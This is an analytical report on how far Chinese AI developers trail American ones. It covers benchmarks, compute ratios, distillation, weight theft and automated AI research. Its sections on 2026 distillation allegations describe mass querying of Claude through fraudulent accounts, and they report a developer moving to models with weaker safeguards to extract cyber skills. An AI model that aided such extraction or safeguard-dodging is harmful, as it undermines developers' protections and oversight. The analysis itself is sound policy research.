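| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97.8% | 95.0% | −2.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.5 points |
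| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in public software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 points |
| ExploitBench | Attacking software with known flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 points |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 points |

Someone who tested only mathematics would find no gap. CAISI's statistical method reduces this problem because it rates tasks that nearly every model solves as easy, so they have little effect on the comparison between two strong models. An average of raw percentages gives those tasks full weight.

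Unlike most of the other benchmarks, PortBench is secret, and CAISI keeps it that way so developers can't train their models on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also depended on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on those CAISI had chosen before seeing the results.

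Cheating explains at most part of this. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that developers everywhere buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), he writes that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, partly because its scores affect its share price. He still considers the scores of its August model, GLM-5.3, genuine, but he expects the model to be narrower than its American rivals, with most of its strength in writing software.

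Lambert attributes the small gap mainly to when companies release their models. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for testing. If so, the public gap understates the gap between the companies' best internal models. For example, if an American developer holds its models back for three months and a Chinese developer releases at once, a public gap of six months means an internal gap of about nine. Lambert thinks the American companies very likely have far better models in-house than Z.ai and Moonshot do.

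The right figure depends on its purpose. A company choosing a model to write web pages can reasonably look at user votes. For the lead available for safety work, the relevant gap is between the best internal models on difficult tasks, and nobody outside the companies can measure that gap directly. CAISI's tests come closest because they include hard and secret tasks, but they usually cover only models already on the market.

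### The gap and the compute ratio over time

If compute determines capability, the capability gap should change when the compute ratio does. Epoch AI's tentative view in April 2026 was that neither the ratio nor the gap had changed much, and that the steady compute gap explained the steady capability gap.

It gave several reasons for doubting this. The gap in training compute had in fact grown, though not dramatically. Total compute budgets would be a better measure, but Epoch AI lacked enough data on them. Some of the largest training runs also produced disappointing models, so the size of a country's largest run is a poor guide to how good its best model is. Finally, developers in both countries were hurrying to copy OpenAI's first reasoning models during this period. That innovation raised efficiency far more than most do, and may have hidden the effect of compute.

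Other evidence also suggests that the ratio has risen. Epoch AI's count of chip owners shows the Chinese share of world compute falling, and the Hoover Institution article describes a widening gap in computing capacity. Over roughly the same period, the capability lag in months seems to have stayed level or shrunk. The Decoder reports that the British institute put open-weight models six to ten months behind in cyber skills at the start of 2025, and later four to seven months behind. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that extra compute does not lengthen the lead.

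But the lag in months also depends on how fast the follower improves. In June 2024, Chinese models had just passed GPT-4's score of 125.8 on the Epoch index, which left them about four points behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models, at 130. By the end of 2025 the gap had roughly doubled, to nearly nine points, even though the lag had fallen from a peak of 14 months to about eight. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3 when he wrote that "the months are denser now," meaning that more progress happens in each month.

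The effect of a change in the compute ratio would be hard to detect. At recent growth rates, doubling the ratio adds only two to two and a half months to the lead. CAISI's figures for two Chinese models released within a few months of each other differ by about that much. Companies must also install new chips, train a model on them and release it, so a rise in the ratio during 2026 might not be visible in public models until 2027.

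The formula's prediction of six to eight months matches Epoch AI's average of seven, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because the prediction depends on which compute ratio one uses. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between individual developers gives about four months. The ratio between the training runs for GPT-5 and for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model of 2025, is about 16 to 1, which gives eight to ten months. Almost every measured gap falls between four and ten months.

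### Companies that break the pattern

Comparing individual developers is a better test of whether capability follows compute, because their compute differs far more than the national ratio has changed over time. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some models on its index, but it labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Epoch index |
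|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 129.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 136.5 |
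| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 132.7 |

xAI is the clearest case of a developer that got little for its compute. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and scored only two points higher. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored almost three points higher. Epoch AI considers both Grok models probably inefficient for their size. Each was still a strong model when it came out, so the compute wasn't wasted entirely, but another developer could have done much more with it.

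Meta is one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet it trained its released Llama 4 models on about as much compute as DeepSeek used. Llama 4 Scout used slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 and scored nearly seven points lower. Meta had been training a much larger model, Behemoth, at the same time, and reportedly discussed abandoning it. Anyone judging by Meta's chip count would have expected a leading model, but most of those chips never contributed to the models it released.

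DeepSeek and Moonshot did far more with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, came out three months later and scored five points lower than GPT-5. It was about seven months behind the American frontier, slightly closer than the formula predicts for that compute ratio. In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model trained with almost exactly as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model from August. Alibaba's model scored over five points higher. OpenAI may have kept its best methods for its paid products, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers use compute badly. Distillation may account for part of their efficiency. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, told Ostrovsky (2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*) that he expects the gap would be larger without it.

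Among Chinese models, GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, but it beat K3 on many benchmarks a month later. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and spent more compute on the later stages of training. How a developer divides its compute between the stages of training can therefore matter as much as the size of the model.

Artificial Analysis's rankings of November 2026 are consistent with these cases. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places. Neither Meta nor xAI was in the top three, although xAI's parent company, SpaceX, owns the world's largest AI data center. Google was third, although it had more compute than OpenAI by AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate. All three leaders have a great deal of compute, but they don't rank in order of how much they have.

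### Whether compute is necessary or sufficient

xAI and Meta are enough to show that a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a leading model. A single clear exception disproves a claim of that kind, and Grok 3 would remain one even if Epoch AI's estimate of its compute were ten times too high. This also agrees with what Mertens and colleagues found about the large differences in efficiency between models from the same company.

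The case that compute is necessary is weaker but still fairly good. No developer with as little compute as DeepSeek or Moonshot has had the top model on the Epoch index. Chinese developers also describe chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. More recently, Tang Jie of Z.ai suggested that the gap with America might be widening. Both men, however, have an interest in cheaper and easier access to chips.

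However, developers with more compute also tend to have more talent and money, as in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Every top American developer has more compute than any Chinese developer, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of chips from the effects of talent and money. The evidence is also limited because fewer than ten companies have come near the frontier since 2023, and they have published so little about their training that estimates exist for only a few of the models that led the world.

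The compute a developer needs also depends on what its rivals are doing. Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023 and scored 19 points higher. It would have been far ahead of every other model in early 2023, but by November 2025 it was seven months behind, because American developers had also improved their methods and were training with much more compute.

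## How a developer with less compute keeps up

Chinese developers have mostly stayed four to ten months behind the American frontier with a fraction of the compute. They could be doing this by inventing better methods, by copying other developers' methods, or by training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI proposes one test for all of these: a method closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than the developer with more. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute, and a method multiplies the leader's by L and the follower's by F. Then:

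new ratio = R × L ÷ F

A method that triples only the follower's effective compute, for example, cuts a tenfold gap to 3.3.

### Better methods

A shortage of compute could make a developer more inventive. If it can't buy more chips, it has to find ways to use less compute. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering, and a way to train models by trial and error with less compute. A developer with smaller training runs also loses less compute when a risky new design fails. A leader whose runs are many times larger has more reason to stick with a proven design.

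But testing new methods takes compute, and according to Epoch AI, developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Some methods also work much better in large models than in small ones, so a developer that can run only small experiments may miss them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) therefore argues that more compute also leads to better methods, and that this effect will grow as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic wants stricter controls on its Chinese rivals, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI reaches a similar one.

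AI Futures Project goes further and argues that even two to four times as much talent would barely help China. It modelled a research workforce 1,000 times larger than today's, in which every worker matched the best human researchers. Progress became only 25 times faster, because compute for experiments stayed the same. The conclusion about China seems too strong. If the same power law relates talent to speed at every scale, four times the talent would make progress almost twice as fast.

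Past discoveries also suggest that developers with a lot of compute have an advantage. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that these discoveries may not have required much compute, but developers with little compute didn't make them. It expects new methods to help the leaders at least as much as the followers.

### Copying methods

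A developer with less compute can use other developers' discoveries instead of making them all itself. Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and anyone can learn a good deal about a model by using it. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because the developer then knows that the effort will be worthwhile.

Epoch AI gives two examples of how long copying takes. After Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team needed about seven months to build a rival called RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the training compute and scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several developers also imitated o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic took about two weeks. However,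 OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, so the true delays were probably longer.

Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If training takes three months and effective compute at the frontier grows 28 to 50 times a year, the leader's effective compute will grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 in that time. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying were enough.

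American developers can also copy from Chinese ones by reading their papers and studying their models whose weights are public. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The follower may gain somewhat more from copying, since the leader has more worth copying. But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps the follower enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

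### Distillation

To distill a stronger model, the follower writes many tasks, collects the model's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. The most valuable answers include the reasoning that led to them. From these worked solutions, the follower's model learns good methods that the leader found through expensive trial and error.

DeepSeek did this with its own models. It used R1, its first major reasoning model, to produce about 800,000 worked examples, and trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, which is very little by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA):

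| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Copy, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled copy of R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses nearly two-thirds of R1's score on AIME. On GPQA, it scores only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much ability distillation transfers.

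Distillation reduced the compute needed on GPQA by a factor of several and on MATH by a factor of hundreds or more. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that a trailing developer that wants broad ability, not just high scores on a few tests, can cut its compute several-fold but not tenfold. Distilled models often recall fewer facts and do worse outside the benchmarks. A developer that wants its model to reason well in many settings still has to train it by trial and error.

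Distillation meets Epoch AI's test better than new or copied methods do, because the leader has no stronger model to distill. If distillation triples the follower's effective compute, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. At the growth rates above, that is worth three to four months.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

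Two days later, Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded, according to iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In July, American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce called such charges baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

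The later allegations were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately comment. Three American security agencies then called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy, as CyberScoop reported. China's foreign ministry rejected this but did not address the claims about individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

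Outsiders can't check the internet addresses, account data and similar traces that Anthropic used to identify the companies. Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't show how much the exchanges helped. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 per exchange. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1, and enough to matter. On the same assumption, the exchanges in the February allegation against DeepSeek amount to only 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its success.

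The case of Kimi K3 is even less clear. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it (TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model*). But Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, so any copying must have come late in K3's training. In its September report, Anthropic described Moonshot as targeting Opus models and Z.ai as targeting Fable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many experts doubted distillation could account for K3's abilities. Moonshot may well have both distilled Claude and built a strong model through its own work.

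### Stolen weights

A follower that steals a model's weights has the model itself, not just the samples of what it can do that distillation provides. A single theft could therefore eliminate a capability lead immediately, whether it was one month or two years, however much more compute the leader has. Theft also easily passes Epoch AI's test, because a leader gains little from stealing a weaker model.

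The thief could also train other models on the stolen model's outputs, without needing fake accounts or having requests blocked. Keeping a model private would then no longer protect it. In written testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood listed espionage and distillation among the ways Chinese companies and state-backed operatives might obtain American AI. Methods can be stolen too. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

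Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the chips, staff or experimental results behind the next one, so the leader would regain a lead when it finished its next model, unless someone stole that one too. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both American weights and methods but still remains three to six months behind through 2028.

### Following and overtaking

Copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up. A distilled model learns from what its teacher can already do, although its developer can then train it further and may pass the teacher in a narrow field. To overtake the leader, a developer needs more compute or better methods that the leader doesn't have.

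Catching up makes overtaking easier. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute needs a private breakthrough worth a factor of ten to catch up. If distillation has reduced the gap to a factor of 3.3, a private breakthrough worth slightly more than that would put the follower ahead. If the leaders paused, a follower that depended on distillation would come close to their level and then lose its source of better training data, so it would have to rely on its own methods and chips to improve further.

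Distillation becomes less useful when leaders keep their best models private, because followers can't send those models any tasks. Suppose a leader uses a new model only internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower then needs a month to collect answers and two months to train on them. The follower's model comes out seven months after the leader had that capability, and by then the leader has probably built something better. Anthropic reports distillation attempts by seven Chinese developers against its public models, but none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. However, a leader that keeps a model private loses revenue that could have paid for more chips.

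Developers can also release a model and make it harder to distill. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the text less useful for training. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards led Z.ai to give up trying to extract the model's cyber skills and turn to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Z.ai thought were weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Protecting one company's model therefore achieves little while a rival offers a nearly equal model with weaker defences.

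### Tighter access in November 2026

By late 2026, Chinese developers were losing access to both American models and American chips. The November rule on remote access applies to any foreign data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Moonshot is especially vulnerable to this rule because it trains on rented chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report that such chips were crucial to Kimi K3.

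Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to anonymous sources (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

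Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a Chinese model is four months behind when it comes out, and nobody in China releases a better one until its successor arrives. With six months between models, the lag rises from four months to ten and averages seven. With twelve months, it rises to sixteen and averages ten. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because several developers there release models at different times.

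The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports a similar estimate from DeepSeek researchers, who thought that losing distillation entirely could increase their lag from 3–6 months to 9 months. At the growth rates above, the extra three to six months correspond to losing a factor of 2 to 7 in effective compute, which fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves several-fold in compute. The News International doesn't say where it got the estimate, so this is only weak confirmation.

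Most of the other November evidence also comes from a few anonymous sources, whose claims several outlets repeated. AI companies often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. Access to chips and access to model outputs tightened within a few months of each other, so it will be hard to tell which mattered more. Moonshot is also looking for alternatives, including Chinese chips and rented capacity in Europe.

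### Whether scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient

Some critics argue that export controls have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Chinese models are also cheap to use. Fortune listed K3 at $15 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 at 87 cents, when Fable cost $50. But a low price may reflect a thin profit margin as well as low costs.

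Much of this efficiency would probably have appeared without the controls. If software progress is tenfold a year, any developer can match a rival's level from seven months earlier with about a quarter of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed further. Just Security argues that China's apparent gains did not come from engineering alone. AI Futures Project says that DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect, and that its real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the $6 million in early reports. It also judges that American models released around the same time as R1 offered better performance for their price.

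Nobody knows how the same developers would have done with plenty of chips, so nobody can show that scarcity caused the efficiency. Even if scarcity did cause it, the leaders can adopt any method that Chinese developers publish, so the gain would often fail Epoch AI's test. Methods designed for Chinese chips are an exception, because American developers have little use for them. Z.ai has already opened part of a data center that runs on such chips.

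GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be the best test so far of whether scarcity makes developers efficient enough to compensate for it, because their developers have had less access to both chips and American models. If it does, the two models should be no further behind the frontier than their predecessors were, though GLM-5.5 is already late.

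## What more compute buys when AI does the work

A developer with few chips can copy a stronger model's skills, but it still has few chips to run the copy on. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim argued that the real American advantage is having more chips to run AI systems on. He compared these systems to "virtual employees". An economy can employ only as many as its chips can run, so ten times the compute allows ten times as many, whether they work on logistics, drug discovery or AI research. Heim expected the advantage to compound, since companies can reinvest what these workers earn. His tenfold figure is generous, because a chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

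Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. They didn't on Epoch AI's index, but his argument works even if the models are equally good. Parrack makes a similar argument with a ratio of nine to one, and adds that some of the AI workers can do AI research. A lead in chips would then produce a lead in models too.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Anthropic reports that AI already completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

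It is less clear that this has sped up AI progress. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, although Anthropic's Mythos models are on a steeper trend on the company's own benchmarks. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while a simple forecast by the research organisation METR predicts that AI will do over 99 percent of its tasks by 2032. Parrack's argument is therefore mostly about the next few years.

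### From more chips to faster research

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If that relationship held, a hundred times the compute would make research ten times as fast.

Extra researchers add less and less because some of them duplicate each other's work, and because many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic model of this:

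yearly improvement in methods = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of the methods a developer already has. F is the developer's total research effort, which combines compute for experiments (K) with labour (L), including both people and AI copies. The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. There is no penalty when λ is 1, and speed grows with the square root of effort when λ is 0.5. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and θ is a constant.

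In this model, research effort (F) doubles if both inputs double, so a developer with 3.5 times as much of each has 3.5 times the effort. Parrack's 1.9 then corresponds to a λ of about 0.5.

At present, more chips don't bring proportionally more labour, because people still do much of the research. Suppose two developers each employ 2,000 researchers, and their AI copies do the work of another 7,000 people at the leader and 2,000 at the follower. The leader then has the equivalent of 9,000 workers to the follower's 4,000, or 2.25 times as many. If the copies did the work of 3.5 million and 1 million people, the human staff would hardly matter, and the leader would have almost exactly 3.5 times as many workers. Parrack therefore expects a compute lead to become more valuable as AI improves.

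Having many AI researchers doesn't help much if they can't test their ideas. AI Futures Project's figure of a 25-fold speedup from a thousandfold larger workforce implies an exponent of about 0.47 for labour alone, so 3.5 times the labour would make research 1.8 times as fast. Parrack's developer also has 3.5 times the compute for experiments, so on this model its advantage should be greater than 1.8, and the figure of 1.9 may be too low. AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company considers compute more important.

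Whitfill and Wu studied whether labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an *elasticity of substitution* of 2.6. A value above 1 means that more of one input can largely make up for less of the other.

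Frontier models also grew during those years, so an experiment close to the size of a frontier model became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both results are uncertain, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, for lack of data, assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

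The disagreement over whether labour or experiments are the bottleneck matters less when comparing two developers, because the leader can run 3.5 times as many AI researchers or 3.5 times as many experiments. It can't use the same chips for both at once, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI researchers and compute for their experiments as separate inputs.

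Extra copies of a model also can't do work the model isn't capable of. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that gets more research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only humans can do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. A slightly better model could then speed up research more than running several times as many copies.

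### When the lag grows

For most of the past decade, the developers with the most compute haven't left everyone else behind, although a developer that does research 1.9 times as fast should pull further ahead every month. Whether a compute leader pulls further ahead depends on what drives progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, of which Whitfill is also an author, assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that limits progress in methods. A *software-only takeoff*, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without any new chips, is then impossible. New ideas get harder to find, and developers keep up the pace by buying more compute. In the long run:

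growth rate of methods = constant × growth rate of compute for experiments

Two developers whose compute grows equally fast therefore improve equally fast, and the lag between them stays the same. If they share nothing, the follower's methods will be as good as the leader's are now once it has as much compute as the leader has now. If the leader has 3.5 times as much compute and both grow fivefold a year, that takes ln(3.5) ÷ ln(5) = 0.78 years, or about nine months. If the follower could copy every method immediately, the lag would be about four months at the fastest growth rate estimated earlier. Measured gaps of four to ten months mostly fall between these two, as one would expect if methods leak slowly.

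If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the nine-month lag would grow to sixteen months, but everyone's progress would also slow. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and his co-authors projected that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if past trends continued.

Now suppose that AI copies do all of the research, and that they can make up for a shortage of experiments. Better methods let a developer run more copies on the same chips, and those copies find still better methods. Whether this feedback speeds up or dies out depends on the *returns to research effort*, written r. In Whitfill and Wu's notation:

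r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with a lot of uncertainty. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

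Suppose a leader and a follower automate their research on the same day with equally good methods. The leader has 3.5 times as much compute as the follower, neither gets more, and neither learns from the other. The leader then makes the same progress 1.87 times as fast. The follower needs 11 months to get as far as the leader did in 6, and almost 34 months to get as far as the leader did in 18. The lag grows from 5 months to nearly 16, although the compute ratio stays the same.

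The effect of that lag depends on r. The ratio between the efficiency of the two developers' methods settles at a fixed value if r is below 1 and keeps growing if r is above 1. Suppose the leader becomes ten times as fast in 18 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example. By Whitfill and Wu's equation, the follower is then improving only about as fast as the leader was at the start, so the leader's advantage in speed has grown from 1.9-fold to almost tenfold.

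This is the best argument that a modest compute lead could become decisive, but several things could prevent that. If research is limited by experiments that must grow with frontier models, the lag stays fixed, as in the paper on time horizons. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed, because researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small experiments. Training time is another obstacle, since a frontier run can take three months or more. The leader's extra researchers can't speed up a run already under way, though they may find ways to improve the same model without starting again.

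Leaks also limit the lag. A follower that gets each of the leader's methods three months late can't fall more than three months behind in methods, however fast the leader's research is. Epoch AI points out that such a follower also avoids most of the cost of making the discoveries. Stricter security would reduce leaks but could slow the leader's research, and AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if they had to work on a secure military base without their phones.

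Chinese developers may also use American AI models to do some of their research. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists this help among the things Chinese progress depends on, separately from distillation and smuggled chips. An American lead compounds less if Chinese researchers can rent the AI models that produced it. American companies could limit this by keeping their best models private.

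Even three months can matter a lot when AI progress is accelerating. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make as much progress in that time as now takes two and a half years.

### How many AI workers a ninefold lead provides

Parrack's second argument doesn't require faster research. If American and Chinese models stayed equally good, he argues, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. This is simple division, and it is right only if both countries use the same share of their chips to run AI and need the same amount of compute for each worker:

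ratio of AI workers = compute ratio × (US share used to run AI ÷ Chinese share) × (compute per Chinese worker ÷ compute per American worker)

Chinese developers have worked hard on the last term. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described their methods to the US House of Representatives in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He says that Chinese models rely heavily on designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, and that Alibaba and Moonshot store numbers in fewer bits, which reduces the compute needed to run a model. American developers do these things too, but Chan thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research. If a Chinese AI worker needed half as much compute as an equally good American one, the ratio would be 4.5 to 1.

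Bresnick found that American chips also run Chinese models. This hurts American developers more than it weakens Heim's argument. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. An American company that runs Qwen in an American data center still gets its AI worker, but an American developer loses a sale.

Parrack calls the ninefold figure something of a floor, because the United States could match China's research compute and still have 17 times as much left for running AI. That ratio depends on how each country divides its chips. The table assumes that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that China splits its compute evenly between research and running AI.

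| How American developers use their compute | US to China, compute for running AI |
|---|---|
| One developer matches all of China's research, and the rest do none | 17 to 1 |
| Each developer matches only its Chinese counterpart | 15 to 1 |
| Five developers each match all of China's research | 13 to 1 |
| Half for research and half to run AI | 9 to 1 |
| 19 percent to serve customers | 3.4 to 1 |

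More generally, the ratio is 18 − n if n American developers each match all of China's research. Parrack thinks each could do so with a small fraction of its compute, but on AI Futures Project's 2025 estimates of each company's compute, Google would need 28 percent of its total and OpenAI between 42 and 83 percent. Parrack's claim is easier to defend if Chinese research remains divided among several companies. A developer with 3.5 times its counterpart's compute could then match half of that compute with a seventh of its own, which gives the 15 to 1 in the table.

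The last row uses figures from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that developers publish how they use their chips. In its example disclosure, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. These figures are illustrative, but if all American compute were divided this way, the lead in AI workers would be much smaller than the lead in chips. The ratio could therefore be lower than 9 to 1. The United States could choose a ratio of 17 to 1, but it would have to cut back its research a great deal to get there.

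### When numbers make up for quality

Parrack suggests that the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. Whether that is enough depends on how good the attackers are.

Several copies of a weaker model can replace one copy of a better model if they can try a task repeatedly and any success is easy to recognize. The table uses the earlier 69-step task, where a single mistake means failure, and is calculated as if the copies' mistakes were independent.

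| Chance of getting each step right | One copy succeeds | At least one of nine copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 99.8% |
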